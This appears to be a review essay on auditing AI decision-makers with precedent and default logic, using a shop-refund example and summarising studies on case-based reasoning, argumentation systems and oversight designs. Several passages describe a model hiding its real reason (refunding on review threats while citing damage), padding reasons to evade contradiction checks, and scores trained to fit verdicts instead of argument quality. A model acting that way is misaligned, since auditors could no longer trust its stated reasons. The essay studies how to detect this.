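- p₂: the customer has shopped here for ten years.
- d₁: the request is late.
- d₂: the customer has no receipt.

The first request the model receives has p₁, p₂ and d₁, and the model gives a refund because the kettle arrived broken (p₁). This decision ranks {p₁} above {d₁}. The next request has p₁, d₁ and d₂, and the table shows how the model may decide it.

| Decision | Stated reason | Ranking it adds | Consistent with the first decision? |
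|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Broken | {p₁} above {d₁, d₂} | Yes |
| Refuse | Late | {d₁} above {p₁} | No |
| Refuse | No receipt | {d₂} above {p₁} | Yes |
| Refuse | Late and no receipt | {d₁, d₂} above {p₁} | Yes |

The model may refuse this customer, but it can't give lateness alone as its reason. If she had kept her receipt, lateness would have been the only possible reason for refusing, so the model would have had to give the refund. We can therefore use a record to predict some of the model's decisions.

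*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two alternatives, one stricter and one more lenient. In the strict model, an earlier decision binds whenever its reason applies, so every customer with a broken kettle would get a refund. In the result model, an earlier decision binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. The customer without a receipt has a weaker case than the first customer, so the result model would let the shop refuse her for any reason. The result model suits systems that don't state their reasons, because it needs only the facts and outcomes.

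Because the reason model compares sets of factors, it can handle some cases of accrual. For example, a broken kettle may outweigh lateness alone but be outweighed by lateness and a missing receipt together. But in the model, adding a factor to one side never weakens that side's case. It would therefore give the wrong result for the two symptoms that favour Drug A separately but not together.

### Checking an AI system's record

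An auditor doesn't need to work out every ranking. It follows from the definitions that two decisions c and c′, with stated reasons R and R′, contradict each other exactly when they went opposite ways and

R ⊆ Con(c′) and R′ ⊆ Con(c).

The reason given for each decision was also present in the other case, where it was outweighed. A program can check for such conflicts by comparing every refund with every refusal. Preparing the record is harder, because someone has to list all the factors in each request, including those the model did not mention.

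Some contradictions have innocent explanations. "Late" may mean two days in one request and a year in another, and Horty has extended the reason model to handle such differences of degree. The shop may also have changed its policy between the two decisions, so the auditor should compare only decisions made under the same policy. A model that sometimes answers the same request differently will also produce a few contradictions by chance. Once a record contains one contradiction, no new decision can make the whole record consistent, so the auditor should check whether each new decision adds another contradiction.

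A model can also avoid contradictions by citing many considerations at once, because each one it adds can reduce the number of later cases that would contradict its reason. Suppose it refunds a kettle "because of the damage, the customer's loyalty, her prompt reply and the modest price". A later refusal contradicts this reason only if all four considerations were present in the refused request. An auditor could prevent this by requiring the model to name the smallest set of considerations that it treats as enough to justify the refund.

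A model's stated reasons may be consistent across cases without being its real reasons. Suppose a model gives refunds only to customers who threaten to post a bad review, and never mentions the threats. A ten-year customer who wrote late and has no receipt makes such a threat, and the model refunds her broken kettle, citing the damage and her loyalty. It then refuses a new customer who made no threat but whose request is otherwise the same, citing the lateness and the missing receipt. These reasons don't contradict each other, and the shop appears to be rewarding loyalty. In a large record, two cases nearly always differ in some way that the model can cite. Deleting the threat from the first request would expose the real reason, because the model would then refuse the refund.

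A model might also contradict itself across cases even though it accurately reports its reason in each one. This could happen if it gives most weight to whichever consideration comes last, as several models did in moral dilemmas. Comparing its reports would show that a priority it states in one case is a poor predictor of its priority in the next, which is useful to know even if every report is true.

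### Ranking reasons or excluding them

Some legal philosophers think that a precedent excludes opposing reasons instead of outranking them. On this view, the first refund means that lateness gives the shop no reason to refuse a refund for a broken kettle. The damage is then what Raz calls a protected reason, which supports an outcome and excludes reasons against it. Mullins (2020) shows in *Protected Reasons and Precedential Constraint* that the two accounts are in an important sense equivalent. The formula for contradictions suggests why, because we can equally take it to mean that each decision excludes the other's reason. An auditor who checks a record for contradictions therefore can't tell whether the model treats lateness as outweighed or as excluded.

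The accounts have different implications when a decision-maker disagrees with a precedent. English judges, for example, sometimes follow a precedent they openly consider wrong. If precedents exclude reasons, the judge can consistently say that the losing reason is stronger but that the law bars her from using it. If precedents rank reasons instead, she needs a further reason for putting the precedent's ranking above her own.

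They also differ if the auditor links rankings into chains. Suppose the record ranks a broken kettle above lateness, lateness above ten years' custom, and ten years' custom above a missing receipt. If these rankings form a chain, a broken kettle outranks a missing receipt, although the two have never conflicted in a request. Exclusions don't combine this way, just as the Colonel's order to ignore the Major did not cancel the Captain's order.

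Horty is wary of chaining rankings in law because the rankings come from different courts, and a group's combined preferences can be cyclic even when no individual member's are. A cycle is harder to excuse in a single model. But if a company has replaced its model three times in a year, its record is more like that of several courts.

Mullins has since suggested that both accounts are right, and that binding precedents exclude reasons while persuasive ones rank them. A shop could make the same distinction. A manager's ruling on an appeal would exclude the reasons the manager rejected, while the model's earlier decisions would create rankings that the model could revise for a good reason.

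### Which differences matter

The reason model lets a decision-maker depart from a precedent because of any new opposing factor, however trivial. The missing receipt distinguishes the two refund requests, but it hardly matters if the customer has a bank statement that proves the purchase. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which differences matter. The test used factors from CATO, a 1990s program for teaching law students to argue from past cases. CATO links each factor to broader concerns, much as a receipt and a bank statement are both proof of purchase. A difference counts as significant in the test if it weakens one case on one of these concerns and nothing else in that case makes up for it under any of them.

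The six models, all from 2025, worked on invented disputes about trade secrets, with 253 problems for each of three tasks. All six found every difference between the cases they compared. When asked whether a given difference could be emphasised and whether it could be downplayed, GPT-5 got both answers right 92% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 65%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 79%, and the ordinary version scored 30%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. When asked to list all the significant differences between two cases, the reasoning version of Qwen3 did best at 34%, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 11%, and the ordinary version of Qwen3 got none right.

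The last task is harder partly because one error makes the whole list wrong. With four differences to judge, a model that is right 79% of the time on each would get all four right about 38% of the time, close to Qwen3's actual score. The same calculation gives about 72% for GPT-5, more than twice its actual score, so GPT-5 also had trouble combining judgments it could make separately.

Zhang and colleagues found that models reasoned at greater length when their answers were wrong, and they conclude that longer reasoning is not always better. GPT-5, for example, used 45% more text on the middle task when it was wrong than when it was right. But harder problems probably cause both longer reasoning and more errors, and comparing the two versions of Qwen3 suggests that reasoning helps a great deal. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models.

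Alternatively, a language model can read the cases while a program handles the logic. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, tried this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on invented credit card applications. The language model selected the relevant past cases and extracted their factors, and a program built a Dung framework in which more specific cases attack less specific ones with the opposite outcome. The researchers compared this method with giving a language model all the cases in one prompt.

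When the new application had all ten possible factors, the combined system gave the right answer 96–100% of the time, compared with 0–90% for the single prompts. With six factors, it was right only 24–46% of the time and did worse than the single prompts. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that symbolic reasoning becomes more important as factors increase. A simpler explanation is that the relevant past cases were easier to identify with ten factors than with six. A past case was relevant only if the new application had all of its factors. With ten factors, every past case was relevant, so the language model couldn't include an irrelevant one. With six, only about 6% were relevant, and the models tended to include too many, which gave the program irrelevant cases to reason from.

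When given single prompts, the models sometimes failed by just counting the factors for and against an application, even when told to ignore which side each one favoured. So when an auditor sees a careful comparison with past cases, the model may have counted factors instead of making that comparison.

### Looking for factors inside a model

A model must detect a factor before it can act on it. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for CATO's 26 factors in the activations of three small open models. Language models wrote and labelled about 7,000 short passages, each expressing a factor such as a company's failure to protect its secrets. Zhang and Ashley then trained simple classifiers to recognise each factor from the activations of the small models as they read the passages.

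The classifiers scored at least 0.998 for every factor in every model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even a single feature from a sparse autoencoder scored between 0.86 and 1.00. But a classifier given only the words and word pairs in the passages did nearly as well, so the activations may reflect typical wording more than legal meaning. The experiment also didn't test whether altering the activations changed the models' answers, so it shows that the activations contain information about the factors, but not whether the models use it.

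In the smallest model, the best single feature for recognising that a product *could* be reverse-engineered was also the best for recognising that the defendant *had* reverse-engineered it. This could help an auditor, because if a shop's model conflates "the kettle could have broken in transit" with "the kettle broke in transit", its stated reason may not distinguish between the two facts.

### When the model can see past decisions

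Many companies show a model similar past cases along with the written policy. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested how this affects decisions about refunds, warranties and claims. They paraphrased nine real policies, including Airbnb's and Apple's, and selected 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They showed each request with three past cases, which were near-copies of it with facts that made them either stronger or weaker candidates for approval. They varied the recorded decisions on these past cases but kept the facts the same.

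One request sought a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment ran out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved it in three of six runs. DeepSeek was then shown three weaker complaints, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. It denied the request every time when these were marked as denied, and approved it every time when they were marked as approved. In one of the approvals, it explained that the hot water was an advertised amenity that did not work. The policy covers such amenities, so the justification is well formed, but it doesn't mention the past decisions, which had changed the outcome.

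The table shows DeepSeek's approval rates for all 65 requests. Without any past cases, the rate was 51.5%.

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Past cases stronger than the request | Past cases weaker than the request |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

On average, changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised the approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Part of this effect looks like sound reasoning from precedent. If a company has approved weaker requests, it should approve this one, and if it has denied stronger ones, it should deny this one. These two conditions had the highest and lowest approval rates. But denying a weaker request implies nothing about a stronger one, and such denials still lowered the approval rate from 58.5% to 32.1%. Yao and colleagues had also told the models to decide by applying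 the written criteria, which gave the past decisions no authority.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, by 11 to 36 points. Yao and colleagues detected no such tendency in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. All the requests were close calls for DeepSeek, so the effects on ordinary requests are probably smaller.

Telling DeepSeek to disregard the past decisions only partly worked. In a separate run, the effect was 39.0 points without an instruction, 29.1 points with an instruction not to rely on the past decisions, and 21.8 points with a warning that they might have been recorded wrongly and that the written criteria decide. In Horty's terms, both instructions should exclude the past decisions and bring the effect to zero. Instead, they worked as reasons to give the past decisions less weight.

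Past cases affected the models even when no decision was attached, although in the reason model such a case doesn't rank any reasons and so should have no influence. For all six Claude and GPT models, approval rates were 13 to 41 points lower after seeing stronger cases than after seeing weaker ones. For example, having only ten minutes of hot water seems a minor inconvenience compared with having no water at all. Correctly labelled past cases also made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol agree less often with human judges, by 20 and 15 points respectively.

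This makes it harder to use a model's record to check it. If DeepSeek can see its earlier decisions, it will tend to repeat them, and its record may become more consistent without its stated reasons becoming more accurate. It will also repeat mistakes. When researchers reversed every decision in a database of past cases and a search program chose which cases to show DeepSeek, its approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the reversed decisions. An auditor should therefore find out which past cases the model saw and test it without them.

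### Justifying a classifier with past cases

Many automated decisions come from classifiers that give no reasons. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma propose justifying these classifiers' outputs as a lawyer would, by citing similar past cases and arguing about the similarities and differences. Their method applies to decisions with two outcomes, such as whether to grant a loan or whether to hire an applicant, and they tested it on three data sets. *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, by van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, also studies case-based argument as a formal basis for explaining automated decisions. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) does the reverse, representing a body of precedents as a classifier, with a third output for cases that a judge may decide either way.

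A rejected loan applicant could learn from such a justification that the lender had refused someone with a higher income and fewer debts. She could then dispute the comparison, for example by pointing out that the other person had missed payments. But a separate program builds the justification after the classifier has decided, and the classifier may never have compared the two applicants. To find out whether the justification predicts the classifier's behaviour, an auditor would have to edit her application until the cited case no longer supported a refusal, and see whether the classifier still refused her.

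## Systems that decide by the logic itself

A justification that a separate program builds after a decision may be unrelated to how the system reached it. The alternative is to let the logic compute the decision. In the loan example, a language model could read the application and record only whether the applicant has missed payments, a steady income and unverified payslips. A program would then work out the proper scenarios and approve or refuse the loan. Its derivation would be a faithful account of that step because the derivation produced the decision. Researchers call such systems "faithful by construction".

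The guarantee covers only the calculation. A program that never receives the kettle customer's threat can't give it any weight, but the threat could still influence the model that reads the message. If that model records the kettle as broken only when the customer makes a threat, the derivation will cite the damage and omit the threat, just as the original justification did.

### A delivery robot that learns from objections

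*Acting for the Right Reasons* applies Horty's logic to an agent that learns by trial and reward. In its example, a robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People wander about, and anyone who falls into the water drowns unless the robot pulls them out. The robot can also knock people off the bridge. A reward for fast delivery would teach it to ignore these dangers, so a program first works out the robot's duties and removes every move incompatible with them. Engineers call such a filter a shield. The robot then chooses the most useful remaining move.

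The robot starts with no defaults. It acquires them from a "moral judge", a person or program that objects to a wrong action and names a reason. Suppose it has already learned two defaults, but not which is stronger:

δ₁ = OnBridge → Wait
δ₂ = Drowning → Rescue

Now one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, in the robot's way. A correction takes five steps.

1. The program records both facts. No move serves both duties, so it adds ¬(Wait ∧ Rescue).
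2. It finds two proper scenarios, {δ₁} and {δ₂}, and picks one at random. Suppose it picks {δ₁}.
3. The shield removes the move towards the drowning person, and the robot stands still.
4. The judge objects that the robot should have carried out a rescue, because someone was drowning.
5. The program checks that it has a default from Drowning to Rescue, and would add one if it didn't. It then ranks this default above every default in the scenario it had picked, which gives δ₁ < δ₂.

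The next time this happens, {δ₂} is the only proper scenario, and the robot goes to the rescue. The judge doesn't need to know any logic, because the feedback has the form of an ordinary complaint.

The fifth step can add a ranking that the complaint doesn't justify. Suppose the robot rightly waits for a pedestrian one night, and the judge objects that it should have switched on a lamp because it was dark. Waiting doesn't conflict with using a lamp, but the program ranks the new default about the lamp above the one about waiting. If the only working lamp on a later night is on the far side of the bridge, the robot will knock a pedestrian into the water to reach it. Horty's reason model of precedent avoids this mistake because a decision ranks its stated reason only above considerations on the opposing side.

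Lisa Dargasz built and tested a working version for the thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. A shield can enforce the duty not to push people off the bridge, but the duty to rescue people takes many steps to fulfil and needs a separately trained network. In the first tests in simulated bridge worlds, the agent learned its defaults from feedback and acted on the duties it derived from them. The judge giving the feedback was a program with fixed rules, so the tests don't show how the agent would cope with people who contradict one another.

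Dargasz also writes that an agent would arguably be reasoning soundly if it pushed someone off the bridge to save a drowning person. Many people would disagree. They could find the exact priority they dispute in the recorded derivation, which can be faithful to the agent's reasoning even if that priority is wrong.

Outside a simulation, the hardest part would be producing the inputs to the logic. *Acting for the Right Reasons* assumes that the relevant facts are already labelled and that someone has specified, for every situation, which moves could begin a rescue. On a real riverbank, a neural network would probably have to supply both the labels and the list of moves, and the derivation would not explain that network's output.

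### Separating what is permitted from what is useful

GRACE is a more general design from some of the same researchers, intended for almost any kind of agent, including language models. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, divide the work among three modules and an outside adviser:

- The moral module applies a default theory to the situation and returns the permitted types of action, such as "report the risk".
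- The decision-making module, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action that serves its goal.
- The guard checks that this action belongs to a permitted type, and blocks it if not.
- The moral advisor, who may be a person or a committee, objects to wrong actions and gives reasons.

Their worked case is a hypothetical therapy assistant. It starts with a default to protect sensitive information and a stronger default to follow the patient's wishes:

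δ₁ = Sensitive → Protect
δ₂ = Wish → Follow
δ₁ < δ₂

A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The patient's location is sensitive, so the moral module requires the assistant to keep it private. The assistant can't alert anyone effectively without sharing the location, so it does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the module adds the rule δ₃ = Harm → Report, which takes priority over δ₁ (δ₁ < δ₃).

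In a second version, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. Reporting now outranks privacy, but it is not ranked against the patient's wish. The moral module therefore permits either reporting or staying silent, and the language model in the decision-making module chooses, perhaps by estimating how serious the danger is. This leaves the most important question, whether to call for help, to the part of the system that is hardest to inspect. If the assistant stayed silent, the logic's derivation would correctly show that it was allowed to, but wouldn't explain why it chose to.

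A safer design would pass such ties to a person. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people set an agent's rules, values and constraints before it acts, along with conditions under which it must hand over to a human. An obvious condition to include would be a conflict between two proper scenarios over whether to call an ambulance.

The case also shows that the choice between Horty's two definitions of defeat can matter in practice. Under the preliminary definition, the proper scenarios are {δ₂} and {δ₃}. The default about reporting defeats the one about privacy even in {δ₂}, where the assistant reports nothing. An assistant that respects the patient's wish would then have no duty to keep the location private, and could mention it to the patient's employer. Under the refined definition, the proper scenarios are {δ₁, δ₂} and {δ₃}, so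 the assistant still has the duty of privacy unless it reports the danger. Jahn and colleagues give a solution that permits following the wish or reporting the harm, and they don't mention privacy, which matches the preliminary definition.

If the assistant decides to phone for help, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service. It is much harder to check whether a paragraph of advice respects a patient's wish, and Jahn and colleagues accept that some checks will be probabilistic at best. The moral module also depends on another part of the system to infer from the message that harm is foreseeable. If a patient only hints at self-harm and the system misses the hint, δ₃ is never triggered.

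Two proof-of-concept implementations exist, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues are still developing the full system. They plan to measure how much it reduces performance, how reliably it follows its norms and whether real overseers can correct it.

### Verdicts computed from arguments

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to supply reasons and a fixed formula to weigh them when judging whether a claim is true. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, then, in separate prompts, scores how compelling each is from 0 to 1. In a deeper version, it also writes and scores an argument for and against each of those two arguments.

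The formula first combines the arguments on each side. If the supporting arguments have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, and the attacking ones a₁, a₂ and so on, then

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…
A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

The claim has a starting score b, and its final strength is

b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is at least A, and
b − b(A − S) otherwise.

The system calls the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

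One claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, that his works were once controversial, scored 0.85, and the attacking argument, about a lack of precise historical records, scored 0.70. The final strength was 0.75, so the verdict was "true", whereas the same model answered "false" both when asked directly and after a chain of thought. With a neutral starting score of 0.5, these arguments would have produced a final strength of only 0.575. A final strength of 0.75 requires a starting score of about 0.71, so the model had already rated the claim as probably true, and the two arguments added only about 0.04.

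For their main results, Freedman and colleagues used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, from existing tests of common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medical knowledge. The table shows accuracy averaged over seven models, with one argument on each side.

| Source of the claims | Chain of thought | Arguments plus the model's own score for the claim | Arguments alone |
|---|---|---|---|
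| Common misconceptions | 74% | 74% | 67% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 68% | 66% | 60% |
| Medical exams | 62% | 58% | 55% |

The system is nearly as accurate as chain of thought only if the model also scores the claim itself, and the model gives no reason for that score. When the decision depends on the arguments alone, accuracy falls 7 to 8 points below chain of thought. Adding the second layer of arguments recovers at most about 2 points. GPT-4o, the largest model in the study, was run only on the medical test and was more accurate throughout, but the gap was wider, with 85% accuracy for chain of thought and 74% for arguments alone.

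Hidden influences can also affect the scores for the arguments. A shop's model might score "the kettle arrived broken" at 0.9 when the customer makes a threat and 0.5 when she doesn't. Comparing the scores with and without the threat would show which ones it changed, even if the verdict stayed the same.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) says the verdict depends heavily on how the scores are estimated. It compares simply asking the model for the scores with three more elaborate methods, across 36 combinations of models, data and settings. Later work from the same group reports that asking the model has worked best, but that doesn't explain why an argument gets a score of 0.85 rather than 0.6.

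The formula also determines how reasons accrue. Two supporting arguments of 0.6 have a combined strength of 0.84, even if the second only restates the first. Freedman and colleagues prove that adding a supporting argument never lowers a claim's strength. This makes the effect of a user's objection predictable, but it gives the wrong result for reasons that work against each other, like the two symptoms in the Drug A example. The formula also treats undercutting as a loss of weight, a view Horty argued against.

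### Training a model to score arguments

If only the arguments decide the answer, they need better scores. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) fix every claim's starting score at 0.5 and train a model to score the arguments. The system answers "uncertain" when the claim's final strength is between one third and two thirds.

On 750 claims divided equally among the three answers, arguments with untrained scores gave the right verdict 58.5% of the time, and arguments with trained scores did so 67.7% of the time. The same model was right 63.5% of the time when it answered directly, and 65.9% after being trained to do so. On 1,746 real-world claims, training the scores raised accuracy, averaged over the three answers, from 40.6% to 46.0%, while the best model trained to answer directly reached 48.5%. So a system that relies only on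 its arguments can be about as accurate as one that answers directly, at least in a model with 8 billion parameters.

However, the training rewards any scores that lead to the right verdict, whether or not they reflect the quality of the arguments. The scorer receives the claim along with each argument, so it could learn to recognise true claims and give high scores to any argument that supports them. The explanation would then list arguments that had little to do with the verdict.

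There is some evidence of this. Freedman and colleagues measured how closely the scores matched the expected order of argument quality, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The untrained scorer reached 0.88, but the trained scorer that got 67.7% of the verdicts right reached only 0.71. When they also trained this scorer on the order and on consistency between paraphrases, agreement rose to 0.92, but accuracy on the 750 claims fell to 58.4%, about the same as without training. This is only suggestive, because GPT-5 supplied the expected order and the extra training didn't reduce accuracy on the real-world claims. Still, accuracy alone can't show that a score measures the strength of a reason.

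### Translating text into a logic program

The logic can also check an answer instead of producing it. In Galitsky's *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification*, a language model answers a question and then translates the relevant text into a defeasible logic program, in which only some rules allow exceptions. A solver runs the program, and the system compares the result with the original answer. In one example, high uric acid and inflammation on one side of the body suggest gout, while fever and symmetrical inflammation suggest immune arthritis, and fever gives the second rule priority. If the model's answer is gout and the solver's result is immune arthritis, the system reports a hallucination.

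Galitsky tested this on three sets of 1,000 answers, after inserting incompatible details into half of them. The scores combine the share of faulty answers caught with the share of flags that were correct, and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 alone scored between 0.49 and 0.61. The full system scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.67. A program that flagged every answer would score 0.67, so the full system was useful on only two of the three sets.

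The rules' strengths come partly from sentence structure, with main clauses counting for more than supporting ones. This is reasonable for "the request was late, but the kettle arrived broken", because the wording suggests which consideration the writer thinks more important. It works badly when one clause gives evidence for another. In "the patient has pneumonia, because the X-ray shows an infiltrate", the diagnosis is the main clause, and Galitsky allows it to hold even without the X-ray, so the program can't represent the diagnosis as depending on the X-ray.

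Because the model writes the rules after answering, even a perfect match would show only that it can find rules to support its answer.

Using the solver's result as the answer avoids this problem but doesn't prevent mistakes in translation. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) have a language model translate problems into answer set programs, another nonmonotonic logic, without task-specific instructions. The model then revises its program using structured feedback from the solver. This feedback can expose a program that doesn't run or contradicts itself. But a program that runs without errors may still have mistranslated "no refund without a receipt" as "a refund for anyone with a receipt", and its derivation would then accurately show how the answer follows from the wrong policy.

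### Correcting a system, and what it costs

A customer who spots such a mistake will want it corrected for other people too. In the 2024 argument system, a correction affects only the case at hand, because the model writes new arguments for every claim. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system that uses reusable arguments to recommend treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads four clinical guidelines and writes general arguments for and against each of nine treatments, with the conditions under which each argument applies. For a new patient, the model only extracts the relevant facts. A program then discards the arguments that don't apply and scores every treatment.

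The test used 360 invented patients, and an oncologist reviewed the rules that determined the right answers. The best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of the answers, compared with 86.3% for the same model when it scored the treatments directly. But accuracy ranged from 44% to 88% across the 16 versions, because a fault in the general arguments affects every patient. ArgEval generated at most 2.3 million tokens, or pieces of text, compared with at least 5.4 million for direct scoring and almost 20 million for writing new arguments for each patient.

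Dejl and colleagues then corrected a weaker version by examining the case of one elderly patient. The system had ranked high-dose radiotherapy and surgery above a more suitable drug. Four arguments about patients in good general condition had outweighed two correct arguments that elderly patients usually do better with a lower dose of radiation, so the researchers adjusted the scores. The arguments against surgery were also correct, but the language model had not inferred that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The researchers therefore clarified the descriptions of two facts the model had to extract.

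Together, these changes raised the match rate for all 360 patients from 80.1% to 87.8%. The patients differed in only four medically relevant facts, so a correction for one patient was bound to affect many others. Real patients would vary much more. The error about surgery is also a kind that is easy to miss in a derivation. The calculation was correct, and only someone who expected an objection to surgery would have noticed that it was missing.

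Users can contest these systems in different ways. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, lowering the score of a fallacious argument from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected the verdict. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) shows the arguments in a diagram and lets users add their own. A chain of thought offers less, because correcting a written step is not guaranteed to change the answer. But anyone who can set the scores freely can get whatever verdict they want, and there is no obvious way to settle whether an argument deserves 0.5 or 0.6. Priorities are easier to argue about. For example, a customer can object that damage should outrank lateness, and the shop can ask whether she would accept the same ranking for every other customer.

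The Horty-based systems require more work from people in return. Baum, Kiener and colleagues point out that a human assistant picks up an employer's plans and values through training and conversation, whereas people have to state them explicitly for an AI agent, then inspect what it did and revise the instructions. They distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the shop, these failures could be, in order, a policy that omits damage caused by the courier, a program that defines "broken" as "does not switch on", an agent that pays a refund the program rejected, and a manager who never reads the log.

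Refunds suit this approach because a few facts and a written policy are enough to decide most of them. The shop could have an ordinary program make the decision and use a language model only to read the emails. An auditor would then delete the threat from the customer's message and check whether the model still records the kettle as broken.
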